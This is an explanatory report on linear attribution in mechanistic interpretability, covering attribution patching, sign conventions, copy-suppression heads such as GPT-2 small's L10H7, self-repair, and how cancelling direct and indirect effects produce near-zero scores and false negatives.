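# Cancellation of positive and negative contributions in linear attribution

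## What does a linear attribution score measure, and what does its sign mean?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its output. A language model has many such parts, and an early step in most studies is to score how much each one contributed to some behaviour. Linear attribution takes little compute. It multiplies the change in a part's activation (the values the part puts out) by a gradient (the rate at which the output responds to those values) and adds up the products. These products can be positive or negative, so they can offset each other and give a total near zero even when the individual effects are large, which is called cancellation. For example, a part may raise the output through one route and lower it through another, or raise it on one prompt and lower it on the next.

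### The residual stream

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token position. Researchers call this vector, as it develops from layer to layer, the residual stream, a way of looking at the model that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The stream starts as an embedding of the token. Each layer then adds to it. Attention heads bring in information from other positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms what is already at the position. *From Concepts to Components* (2025) writes the update at layer l, for a model with H heads per layer, as

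r_l = r_(l−1) + (a_(l,1) + … + a_(l,H)) + m_l

where r is the stream, each a is one head's output and m is the MLP's output. Nothing gets overwritten, so the final vector is the embedding plus every output added along the way. GPT-2 small, the model behind many of the experiments in this field, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, which makes 144 heads and 12 MLPs adding to the sum. A component is any part that can have a score: a head, a neuron, an MLP layer or a learned feature, sometimes at one token position only. L10H7 stands for layer 10, head 7.

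*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that the terms in this sum depend on one another. Adding a vector v to the stream at one layer changes the input to every later layer, and those layers respond non-linearly, so the final vector does not simply shift by v. A component therefore has a direct effect, which reaches the output through the residual stream alone, and an indirect effect, which passes through later layers. These two effects can have opposite signs.

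### Logits and the logit difference

In the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", the right next word is "John", the indirect object. At the last position, the model rescales the final stream vector (layer norm) and multiplies it by a matrix to get one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports a mean logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences of this type, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is the exponential of their logit difference, so a difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

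A metric is the single number used to measure the behaviour under study, and the logit difference suits a model built as a sum. Apart from the rescaling, it measures how far the final vector points in one fixed direction, so each term of the sum adds its own amount. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1, which raises the logit difference by 1 whatever the other components do. The effect on probability depends on the starting logits, so adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

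The subtraction also removes anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as the mechanism for predicting that a name comes next. It cannot show whether "John" went up or "Mary" went down, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the separate logits as well. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the metric partly because it can detect components that work against the right answer.

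### Activation patching

Activation patching measures a component's effect by swapping its activation for the one it has on another prompt. With the sentence above as the clean prompt, a suitable corrupted prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store all activations.
2. Run the clean prompt again, overwrite component n with its stored activation from the corrupted prompt, and let everything downstream recompute.
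3. Compare the metric, still "John" minus "Mary", with its value in the untouched clean run.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write the resulting effect as

I(n) = metric(clean run with n patched) − metric(clean run)

If the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run and 2.7 after the patch, I(n) is −0.8.

The number depends on the pair of prompts as much as on the component. Both prompts are in English and call for a name, so a component that handles only those facts behaves the same in both runs, and patching it changes nothing. The first nine tokens of the two sentences are also identical. Each position in these models can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so every component has exactly the same activation at those nine positions in both runs and an effect of exactly zero there. Such a zero means only that the component's activity does not vary with the one name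 that differs; the component may still be active in both runs.

Patching requires one forward pass (one run of the model) for each component. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch in the model Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and each prompt pair needs its own set of passes.

### The first-order estimate

Attribution patching, or AtP, replaces those separate runs with calculus. Fix the clean prompt and let f(a) be the metric as a function of component n's activation a, with later layers recomputed as usual. The patching effect is then f(a_corrupted) − f(a_clean). Write δ for the change in activation, a_corrupted − a_clean. A Taylor expansion around the clean activation gives

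f(a_clean + δ) = f(a_clean) + δ · gradient + ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms

where the gradient is that of f at a_clean and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. Dropping everything after the gradient term leaves the estimate:

Î(n) = (a_corrupted − a_clean) · gradient of the metric at a_clean

The dot product multiplies each coordinate of the change by the matching coordinate of the gradient and sums the results. For a neuron whose activation is 2.0 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one, with a gradient of 0.4, the estimate is (0.5 − 2.0) × 0.4 = −0.6.

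Attribution patching is faster than activation patching because backpropagation computes the gradient for every activation in the model in one backward pass. Two forward passes and one backward pass are therefore enough to score all components on a prompt pair. Nanda estimates the speed-up for GPT-2 XL in *Attribution Patching*, the post that introduced the technique. The model has 48 layers of 25 heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four forward passes and is about 30,000 times faster. According to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), activation patching needs on the order of n × k forward passes for n prompts and k components, while attribution patching needs on the order of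 n.

The estimate is exact only if the metric is linear in the activation. In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 small, it worked well for the outputs of attention heads and of most layers, but poorly for the first MLP and for whole residual-stream vectors, where a patch changes a large share of what the later layers receive. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error to non-linearities downstream of the patched component. When the dropped curvature term ½ δᵀHδ is about as large as the estimate, the estimate can be far off in size or even have the wrong sign. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a 2025 survey listed the adequacy of the first-order approximation as an open problem, and offers a partial answer. Attribution patching is still the usual low-compute first pass. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026)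 starts from its scores and uses a limited number of exact patches to correct them.

### What the sign means

A positive component raises the metric and a negative component lowers it, so removing a negative component makes the model do better on that metric. I(n) has the opposite sign because patching removes the component's normal contribution. For example, the logit difference falls when a helpful head loses its clean activation. From here on, this report therefore uses −I(n) as the signed score, or −Î(n) for estimates, with the logit difference as the metric and corrupted activations patched into the clean run. The neuron in the example above has a signed score of +0.6. The absolute score is the signed score without its sign.

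Published work follows several conventions, and the sign of the raw effect depends on the metric and the direction of patching. A loss, such as the negative log-probability of the right token, falls when the model does better, so patching corrupted activations into a helpful component raises it. Putting corrupted activations into the clean run is called noising, and putting clean activations into the corrupted run is called denoising. Denoising a helpful component restores the right answer, so the logit difference goes up.

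| Direction of patching | Metric | Raw effect of a positive component | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | Logit difference | Negative | Wang and colleagues |
| Noising | Loss | Positive | Kramár and colleagues |
| Denoising | Logit difference | Positive | Nanda |
| Denoising | Loss | Negative | |

Wang and colleagues found that patching L9H9 lowers the logit difference, while patching L10H7 raises it. By the convention in the first row, L9H9 is therefore a positive component and L10H7 is a negative one.

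Changing the sign only roughly converts one row into another. For example, a component that raises the logits of "John" and "Mary" by the same amount has no effect on the logit difference but can still lower the loss. Noising and denoising can also give different results about whether a component matters at all. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component C that is active only if both A and B are. Noising A alone switches C off, but denoising A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted. Attribution patching has the same asymmetry because it takes the gradient at the clean run for noising and at the corrupted run for denoising.

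Many published scores are unsigned. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applies the same Taylor formula to the connections between components and then takes the absolute value. Kramár and colleagues also define a component's contribution as the magnitude of its effect.

### Where opposite signs meet

Contributions are added at several stages between a single gradient and a published explanation, and positive and negative terms can offset each other at each stage. The signed scores below are invented.

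- Over paths: the gradient for one component adds up every route from it to the output, so a head with +2.0 by the direct route and −1.9 through later layers scores +0.1.
- Over prompts: an average over a dataset mixes sentences on which a component helps with sentences on which it hurts, so +1.5 on one prompt and −1.4 on another average to +0.05.
- Over token positions: the score of a whole head is the sum of its scores at each position, so +0.8 at the final "to" and −0.7 at the second "Mary" make +0.1.
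- Over components: the total for a circuit, the subset of components and connections said to carry out a behaviour, adds helpers to opponents, so one head at +3.0 and another at −2.8 come to +0.2.

Nanda notes that attribution scores add up exactly over positions, and over heads within one layer, because the estimate is linear. Summing across layers counts some effects twice. For example, the score of a head in layer 7 already includes its effect through a head in layer 8, which the layer 8 head's score also includes. In attribution graphs, which link the features active on one prompt by signed effects, nodes also receive both positive and negative terms.

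### Balanced effects and wrongly small estimates

A score near zero can be correct or mistaken, and you can't tell which from the score alone. Two heads could each get an attribution score of +0.1, the sum of +6.0 for the direct effect and −5.9 for the indirect effect.

These figures are accurate for the first head. Its true effect is small because two opposing effects nearly cancel, and activation patching would return the same +0.1. But anyone who drops the head for its low score loses two strong influences on the output. Detecting them requires an experiment that separates the routes, such as the path patching of Wang and colleagues, which replaces a component's activation only along chosen paths.

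The second head's true indirect effect is −5.0, which the linear estimate overshoots by 18%. Its true total effect is +1.0, ten times the score. Kramár and colleagues describe how this can happen when direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. A small relative error in the indirect effect, caused by non-linear steps such as softmax, can then make the estimate orders of magnitude smaller than the real effect. The second head is a false negative, a component with a large measured effect that an attribution method scores near zero. False negatives can also occur without cancellation, when the gradient is near zero at the clean activation but the patch would move the component well beyond this flat region.

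Estimation errors don't necessarily average out either. Zhang and colleagues found that many components' errors have the same sign on a single prompt, and that a component's error tends to recur across prompts.

Activation patching settles which case applies, but it takes one forward pass per component, so the difficulty is choosing which components to patch. Kramár and colleagues run attribution patching first and then check components by activation patching in descending order of absolute score. An overrated component wastes only one run, but an underrated one is far down the list, so finding it may require patching nearly every component, which attribution patching was meant to avoid.

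## Which components of a language model push against its own answer?

In GPT-2 small, two attention heads lower the logit of the right name in the sentences about John and Mary. Wang and colleagues found them while mapping the model's 26-head circuit for the task. They used path patching to measure each head's direct effect on the logits, which was large for only a few heads in the last layers. L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, which they named name mover heads, raise the logit difference. L10H7 and L11H10, which they named negative name mover heads, lower it.

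### Name movers and negative name movers

Both kinds of head work in almost the same way, except that name movers raise the logit of the name they attend to and negative name movers lower it. The name movers attend from the last position to the correct name, with an average attention probability of 0.59, and copy it to the output. To test whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues ran each name through a head's weights as if the head attended only to that name, then checked whether the name was among the five tokens with the highest resulting logits. It was in over 95% of samples for the name movers, against under 20% for an average head. For the negative heads, they flipped the sign of the weights first, and the same test gave 98%, against 12% for an average head.

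Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of removing these heads. They ran the 26-head circuit with every other head fixed at its average activation on similar sentences with three unrelated names.

| Negative heads removed from the circuit | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 3.10 |
| L11H10 | 3.13 |
| L10H7 | 3.27 |
| Both | 4.07 |

Removing L10H7 alone raises the logit difference by 0.17, and removing L11H10 alone raises it by 0.03. Removing both raises it by 0.97, almost five times the sum of the separate gains, so L11H10 lowers the logit difference by 0.80 once L10H7 is gone. Testing the heads only one at a time would make both look nearly irrelevant.

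Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads, by lowering the model's confidence, might help it avoid a large loss when it is wrong.

### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, looked at what L10H7 does on ordinary web text instead of on one type of sentence. They concluded that its main job is to lower the probability of a token that earlier layers predict and that already appears in the context. They call this copy suppression, and it has three steps:

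1. Earlier layers predict a token from the context. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love" again.
2. L10H7 attends from the current position back to the earlier "love".
3. L10H7 writes a vector into the residual stream that lowers the logit of "love". The probability of the other tokens rises, including that of "war".

The same steps explain the result on names. The name movers predict "John", which is already in the sentence, so L10H7 lowers the logit for "John". The mechanism works the same way whether or not the copied token is correct.

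McDougall and colleagues first looked for this pattern in the 5% of completions where L10H7 helped the model most, which account for half of the head's total reduction in loss. They counted a completion as copy suppression if the copied token was among the model's 10 strongest predictions at that point, among the 2 tokens L10H7 attended to most, and among the 10 tokens whose predictions it lowered most. Of the completions they sampled, 80% met all three conditions. In one, the text mentions Adobe users and "easy-to-guess Adobe", and the head lowers the prediction of a third "Adobe" in favour of "passwords".

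Copy suppression also explains anti-induction heads, which had been observed earlier in some large models. An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If B followed A earlier in the text, it predicts B the next time A appears. An anti-induction head lowers the logit of B instead. McDougall and colleagues measured how strongly heads in several models do this on repeated random tokens and how strongly they suppress names. Among heads that do both, the two scores were strongly correlated, and L10H7 had the highest score on both in GPT-2 small. Random tokens have no grammar or indirect objects, so L10H7's opposition can't be specific to the name task.

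### Three tests of the mechanism

An attention head has two sets of weights. Its OV circuit determines what it writes after attending to a position, and its QK circuit determines where it attends. McDougall and colleagues tested each separately and then combined them.

The OV test simulates the head attending to a single token and records how much this changes every logit. Repeating it for the whole vocabulary gives a table with about 50,000 rows and columns, whose diagonal holds each token's effect on its own logit. For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry was among the 10 most negative in its column. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". In a real prompt, a position usually carries information about more than one token, so McDougall and colleagues also tested the head on web text. Where L10H7 gave a position more than 10% of its attention, the token there was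 among the 10 most suppressed in 78.24% of cases. The most suppressed token was often a close variant, such as "prison" when the earlier word was "prisons".

The QK test used a query made up only of the direction that raises one token's logit, and measured the head's attention score for every token in the vocabulary. That token got the highest score in 95.72% of cases. The head seems to respond to predictions, because the match was much weaker when the query represented the token at the current position instead. This comparison was needed because GPT-2 small uses one matrix both to embed tokens and to predict them, so the head could have been matching similar vectors.

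When McDougall and colleagues recomputed L10H7's attention on real text from the prediction directions alone, they recovered only 25% of the head's effect. Adding related tokens and fitting a scale and an offset for each token raised this to 61%. Some other part of the head's query also affects its attention, but they could not identify what it represents.

The third test removes everything L10H7 does except copy suppression. McDougall and colleagues kept what the head copies from the 5% of context tokens that the model predicts most strongly at the current position, and replaced the rest with averages. From what was left, they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the token the head is attending to. They measured the result by KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

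effect explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(whole direct effect removed)

Each D is the average KL divergence from the original model's predictions. The result was 76.9%. Restricting only what the head writes gave 81.1%, and restricting only where it reads from gave 95.2%.

The 76.9% figure depends heavily on the measure. Copy suppression accounts for 82% of the head's net effect on the loss, but only 45% if increases and decreases in loss don't cancel out. KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely tokens, so it misses some cases where the head changes the loss. The test also takes the head's actual attention weights as given, so it shows what L10H7 does when it is active, but not when or how strongly it becomes active. L10H7 scored highest, but many other late heads also kept more than half of their effect when McDougall and colleagues applied the two restrictions to them.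 Some of the 76.9% would therefore appear even for a head that doesn't specialise in copy suppression.

### How a negative head can lower the loss

Training minimizes a model's loss over all text, rather than maximizing its logit difference on one type of sentence. In an invented example, the model without L10H7 continues "All's fair in love and" with "love" at 50% probability and "war" at 25%. Lowering the logit of "love" by 1 reduces its probability to 27% and raises that of "war" to 37%. If "war" comes next, the loss falls by 0.38. If "love" comes next, the loss rises by 0.62. The suppression therefore lowers the average loss if "love" is right in fewer than 38% of such contexts, compared with the 50% the model predicted.

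A suppressing head is useful when the rest of the model gives a copied word too much probability. The name task includes only sentences in which the copied name is right, so the head can only do harm there. The harm is usually small, and GPT-2 small still ranks the right name above the wrong one almost every time.

On web text, McDougall and colleagues found almost as many completions where L10H7 raises the loss as where it lowers it, though it lowers the loss on average. Removing the head's direct effect made the slightly overconfident model slightly underconfident. They warn that better calibration may be a side effect and not the reason the head forms. The head may instead form to correct crude copying that the model learns early in training, and they proposed checking this on models saved at different points in training.

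Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, have since followed the name task through the training of Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters. Early in training, these models tend to pick the wrong name, the one that appears twice. At its lowest, after 2,000 steps, the 160M model picked the right name only 31.7% of the time, although its loss on general text was still falling. They identified a set of heads that copy the repeated name. Replacing these heads' outputs with averages raised the logit difference in every model, by 0.18 to 0.80.

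The suppressing head develops later. At the 160M model's worst point, the head that eventually suppresses the repeated name puts less than 1% of its attention on that name's second mention. When Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the trained weights of this head, or its counterpart in the larger models, into the early models, they recovered 35% to 68% of the improvement that the rest of training brings. This order is consistent with suppression correcting earlier copying, but it doesn't prove that copying causes the suppressing head to form.

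These Pythia heads suppress the *wrong* name, so they count as positive on the same metric that scores L10H7 as negative. A suppressing head's sign depends on which token it suppresses and which answer the metric counts as correct.

### Suppression depends on what it suppresses

L10H7's negative contribution depends on there being a prediction to suppress. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight heads that had done little before, the backup name movers, began to copy the right name. The two negative heads' contributions also became less negative, and L10H7's became slightly positive.

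Researchers call this compensation self-repair. McDougall and colleagues measured how much of it each later head provides by comparing the head's direct contribution to the logit difference before and after they removed the name movers. For example, a head that goes from −2.0 to −0.5 provides 1.5 of repair, even though it still pushes against the right name. The two negative heads together accounted for 39% of the total change, but this figure applies to one task in one small model. The prediction of "John" is also only part of the trigger, because other components of the name movers' output have about as much effect on where L10H7 attends.

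*The Hydra Effect* (2023) uses a toy model to show why cancellation matters for measuring effects. A component writes x, a later component writes f, and the output is y = x + f. If f = −x, the later component cancels the first, and y is 0 for any x. Setting x to 0 therefore doesn't change y, even though the direct effect of x on y, with f held fixed, is the full value of x.

L10H7 is a partial eraser of this kind. It suppresses "John" more strongly when the name movers promote it more strongly, which is why large positive and negative effects tend to occur together. A name mover's indirect effect includes the suppression it triggers, so its score is subject to cancellation over paths.

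It was unclear for some time whether the later heads respond to damage or were opposing the name movers from the start. Removing a component gives only one data point, and both accounts fit it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the strength of the intervention instead. They moved the outputs of L9H6 and L9H9 in steps from their normal values (λ = 1) to the values on a sentence with the two names exchanged (λ = −1). At the midpoint, λ = 0, these heads no longer favour either name. For each later head they fitted a line:

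contribution to the logit difference = constant + γλ

If a head switched on only after damage, its contribution would stay flat at first and then rise as the name movers' signal was reduced. Seven of the ten heads tested followed a straight line instead, and all seven had a negative slope (γ), so they oppose the name movers in the undamaged model too. L10H7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.886, against −0.127 for the next head. Removing the name movers' signal (λ from 1 to 0) therefore raises L10H7's contribution by about 0.89.

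L11H10 was an exception because its response was curved. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled L10H7 along with the name movers, L11H10's response became linear and almost four times as steep. L10H7 had been absorbing most of the signal that L11H10 would otherwise respond to. This agrees with McDougall and colleagues' explanation that once L10H7 has suppressed a prediction, less is left for L11H10 to suppress. This interaction also explains why the circuit's logit difference hardly changes until both heads are removed.

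Ten heads on one task are a small sample, and the lines hold only between the normal and the exchanged values. Self-repair is also much less regular on general text. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that its size varies widely from token to token, even for a single head. It sometimes exceeds the direct effect of the missing head, so removing a helpful head improves the model's performance.

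### Does the GPT-2 picture hold in other models?

Researchers have found components that oppose an answer in many larger models, but the detailed account of L10H7 has carried over less fully. McDougall and colleagues repeated their QK test on GPT-2 Medium, and the two heads that stood out were among its three most negative heads on the name task. They also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models. This was a useful check because dropout (randomly switching off parts of a model during training) or a shared embedding matrix might have explained GPT-2's suppressing heads, and Pythia models use neither. They did not work out the mechanism in GPT-2 Medium or Pythia.

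*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found copy suppression in very small models where the suppressing head works in parallel with the copying head rather than after it. The suppressing head never receives the copying head's output, so its suppression can't be a response to that output.

#### Heads that oppose the right answer

The closest parallel to the negative name movers comes from in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied heads thought to carry information about the task in three Pythia models. Some heads, the writers, support the right answer, and others, the cancellers, suppress it. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task type. Cancellers on one task can support the right answer on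 another, which is consistent with suppression serving some broader purpose. Support and suppression can nearly cancel across the whole group, leaving a small total.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports similar opposition in the Qwen and SmolLM3 models. It identifies 24 "brakes", which oppose the answer, and 20 "readers", which collect the labels from the examples.

*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) found that zeroing a few heads with extreme attribution scores in a 15-billion-parameter model gave up to 271 more correct predictions on one task, but zeroing more heads made accuracy collapse. The gains came from zeroing the most positive heads as well as the most negative ones, so removing suppressing heads can't explain all of them.

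#### Suppression that helps

Other work describes suppression that helps the model reach the right answer, for example when adding "not" to a question makes the original answer wrong. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) restored the outputs of five heads in Gemma 3 12B to their values without the negation. This shifted the model's preference back towards the original answer by 21.4% on a normalised scale, compared with 2.1% for random sets of heads. In the 4B model, the contrast was weaker, with a shift of 29.5% compared with 12.0% for random heads. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) also found attention layers that suppress the original answer, though these layers contribute more by promoting the new one.

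*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studied questions with several right answers and found that attention in the later layers also lowers the logits of answers the model has already given. Most heads helped both to promote new answers and to suppress old ones, so a clean division between name movers and negative name movers may be unusual.

#### Neurons

Much of the opposition in larger models comes from MLP neurons. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) found that suppression neurons, which lower the probability of particular sets of tokens, were most common in the final layers of every model it examined. Other neurons reduce confidence without targeting any token. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes one in the last layer of GPT-2 small that is especially active on repeated text. On such text, holding the neuron at its average activation cut the entropy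 of the model's predictions by up to 70%, making the model far more confident in its copying.

Ahmad and colleagues found the same standing opposition as in GPT-2 when four models judged statements true or false. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. In each model, one or two central neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers then examined 81 later components, mostly neurons, whose weights raise or lower the scores of words about truth. Of these, 52 opposed the central neurons and 16 reinforced them. This ratio may not hold for the model as a whole, because the selection favoured components with a readable link to such words. Some of the opposing effects were large. For example, one Qwen neuron contributed −5.7 to the verdict in the normal model and +8.7 after the researchers strongly reversed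 the central signal.

#### Opposition without an opponent

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) questions how much of this opposition has a purpose. Oskin split the logit of the predicted token in 18 models into direct contributions from single neurons and attention-head channels. The contributions against the token added up to a median of seven times the net total, which means about eight units for the token and seven against it for every unit of net logit. But the opposing contributions are spread thinly over a very large number of components, and Oskin attributes them to the upkeep of the residual stream, not to a competing circuit.

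Oskin also searched for circuits that suppress a rival token. The test used pairs of contexts that end in the same four tokens but lead to different predictions. Removing eight components that promote the winning token changed the prediction in 30% to 72% of pairs, depending on the model. Removing the eight that most suppress the losing token made it the prediction in only 8% to 26% of pairs, and the same procedure would work as often for any other token. The losing token had a positive net contribution in at least 95% of pairs, so it loses mainly because the model promotes the winning token more strongly.

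This doesn't rule out copy suppression, because L10H7 acts on tokens already in the context and Oskin's selection of pairs doesn't ensure that the losing token is one of them. But it does mean that a large negative total is weak evidence for a dedicated suppressing component. The case for L10H7 is stronger because researchers identified the tokens it suppresses, traced the effect to its weights and measured what changes without it.

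## How can a component that matters get a score near zero?

A name mover in GPT-2 small raises the logit of "John" directly, but it also causes the later head L10H7 to lower that logit. The name mover's attribution score is the sum of both effects. If they are nearly equal in size, the score is close to zero, and a small error in either effect can remove almost all of it. A flat gradient can also produce a score near zero without any cancellation.

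### The gradient as a sum over paths

When a component's output changes, the change travels along the residual stream, and each later layer adds its own response to it. For a small change v, the response is Jv, where J is the matrix of that layer's derivatives on the clean prompt. After two later layers, A and then B, the change has become

v + J_A v + J_B v + J_B J_A v

The first term skips both layers, the next two pass through A alone and B alone, and the last passes through A and then B. In an appendix on AtP*, Kramár and colleagues write the gradient at a component n in this form for any number of layers:

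gradient at n = sum over s of (gradient along path s)

Here, s runs over every subset of the layers after n. The empty subset is the direct path, and the other subsets make up the indirect effect. A component with 11 layers after it has 2¹¹ = 2,048 paths, though Kramár and colleagues expect most components' effects to depend very little on most layers.

Multiplying each term by the change in activation gives a score for each path, and these scores add up exactly to the attribution patching score. Backpropagation computes only this total. Each path combines all the heads and neurons in a layer, so some effects may have cancelled within a single term.

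The true effect isn't simply the sum of separate effects along each route, because a large change on one route can alter what happens on another. Path patching can still measure the direct effect, and the rest of the total effect then counts as indirect.

### When cancellation does no harm

Suppose a component has a direct effect of +1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90. Its true total effect is +0.10, and activation patching would return the same value, so a score of 0.10 is correct.

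Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that activation patching gives less weight to a component when later ones compensate for it, and that this could count as a further source of false negatives. Whether such a component matters is debatable. But the direct effect is a poor substitute for activation patching as a general measure of importance, because it is zero for any component that only passes information to other components, including everything at earlier token positions.

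A large direct effect can also be an artefact. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) studied a four-layer model in which heads in layer 2 erase most of what head L0H2 writes. Normally, only about 12% of L0H2's output remains in the residual stream after these heads act. When they removed L0H2's output from what the erasing heads copy, 91% remained, so the erasure is a response to L0H2. The erasing heads also offset about 61% of L0H2's direct contribution to the logit difference between the model's top two predictions.

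Janiak and colleagues then chose prompts on which L0H2 seemed to support the right answer, such as "bottom" after "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". When they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, this apparent support did not change. L0H2's support for "bottom" therefore didn't depend on the prompt, and its large direct effect is a misleading measure of its role.

### How a small error becomes a large one

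When two effects nearly cancel, a small error in the gradient's estimate of one of them can push a component's score close to zero. In the example, the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99 instead of −0.9, so the estimated total is 0.01 instead of 0.1.

| Error in the indirect effect | Estimated indirect effect | Estimated total (true value 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Understated by 10% | −0.81 | 0.19 |
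| None | −0.90 | 0.10 |
| Overstated by 5% | −0.945 | 0.055 |
| Overstated by 10% | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| Overstated by 20% | −1.08 | −0.08 |

If the direct effect is exact and ε is the relative error in the indirect effect, then

relative error in the total = ε × indirect effect / true total

The indirect effect here is nine times the size of the total, so a 10% error in the indirect effect becomes a 90% error in the total. If the indirect effect were +0.90 instead, the true total would be 1.90 and the estimate 1.99, which is less than 5% off.

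The score is a tenth of its true size or less only if the overstatement is between 10% and about 12%. A smaller error leaves more of the score intact, and a larger one gives it the wrong sign. This narrow range fits Kramár and colleagues' description of these false negatives as brittle, and their finding that the false negatives depend on the particular pair of prompts. But a large model has so many components that the overstatement for some can fall within this range by chance.

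The errors in the two effects also have to differ. If the gradient overstated both by 10%, the estimate would be 1.10 − 0.99 = 0.11, which is only 10% too high. Unequal errors are likely, because the direct path to a logit difference is linear except for the final layer norm, while the indirect paths also pass through attention and MLPs. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network after a neuron was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based only on the neuron's own curvature made the estimates worse.

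Errors of 10% are not unusual. Zhang and Wang measured attribution patching's average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the full range of true scores. This error ranged from 7% to 69% across 14 combinations of model and task. These are errors in total effects, so they don't show how large the errors in the indirect effects were.

#### A copying head and a suppressing head

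Copy suppression could produce an error of this size. In an invented example, an early head copies "love" and raises its logit by 1.00. A later suppressing head puts half of its attention on the previous "love" and lowers the logit in proportion to that attention. Patching the copying head reduces the suppressing head's attention score for "love" by 1.1, so its attention to that word falls from 0.50 to 0.25.

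Attention weights come from a softmax, which is steepest at a weight of 0.50 and flattens as the weight falls. The gradient at the clean prompt therefore predicts a fall from 0.50 to 0.225, but the weight actually falls to 0.25. The predicted change of 0.275 is 10% larger than the real change of 0.25, so if the real indirect effect is −0.90, the estimate is −0.99.

The real name movers in GPT-2 small have more paths than this. McDougall and colleagues found that when a name mover copies a name, the backup name movers attend to that name less and so copy it less. This counteracts the name mover, as suppression by the negative heads does. But the path through both L10H7 and L11H10 partly offsets the others, because suppression by L10H7 weakens suppression by L11H10.

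#### Checking an estimate's reliability

Zhang and Wang propose a reliability score for finding untrustworthy estimates:

reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |attribution patching estimate|

The numerator is the curvature term that the first-order estimate leaves out, so a high score means an unreliable estimate, despite the name. If this term accounts for the whole error of 0.09 in the example, the score is 9. If the indirect effect were +0.90 instead, the same error would give a score of about 0.05.

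On the name task, head L4H11 in GPT-2 small has the seventh-largest true effect of all 144 heads, but attribution patching underestimates that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks the head 27th. Its reliability score is 1.32, well above Zhang and Wang's warning level of 0.3. A small estimate raises the score whatever made it small, so the high score doesn't show that cancellation caused the error.

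### How close to balance are real components?

To test for cancellation more directly, Kramár and colleagues compared the size of a component's direct effect with the size of its total effect:

direct effect ratio = |direct effect| / |total effect|

The invented component has a ratio of 1.00 / 0.10 = 10. Any ratio above 1 means the indirect effect opposes the direct one, because otherwise the total would be at least as large as the direct effect.

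Kramár and colleagues calculated this ratio for neurons in Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters. The city in the clean prompt was Barcelona and the correct answer was Spain. In the corrupted prompt, the city was Beijing and the correct answer was China. They counted each neuron separately at each token position, and picked out the most serious false negatives that GradDrop, their remedy for cancellation, had corrected.

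| Neurons | Direct effect ratio |
|---|---|
| Three corrected false negatives | 5.35, 12.2 and 0 |
| Median, neurons with a direct effect | 0.77 |
| Median, all neurons | 0 |

The neurons with ratios of 5.35 and 12.2 fit the explanation well. For the neuron with a ratio of 12.2, the indirect effect must be 11.2 times the size of the total effect if the total has the same sign as the direct effect, or 13.2 times if it has the opposite sign. If the gradient estimated the direct effect correctly, an error of 8% to 9% in the indirect effect would be enough to bring the score to zero. For the neuron with a ratio of 5.35, it would take an error of 16% to 23%.

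The neuron with a ratio of 0 needs another explanation, because it has no direct effect for its indirect effect to cancel. This is true of all neurons at earlier token positions, which can influence the prediction only through attention heads in later layers. Opposing indirect effects are a likely cause of the near-zero estimate. For example, a neuron could contribute +0.60 through one later layer and −0.55 through another, for a total of 0.05. Overstating the negative contribution by 9% would then reduce the estimate to almost nothing. GradDrop corrected the estimate for this neuron, which is consistent with this explanation, but Kramár and colleagues did not identify the paths.

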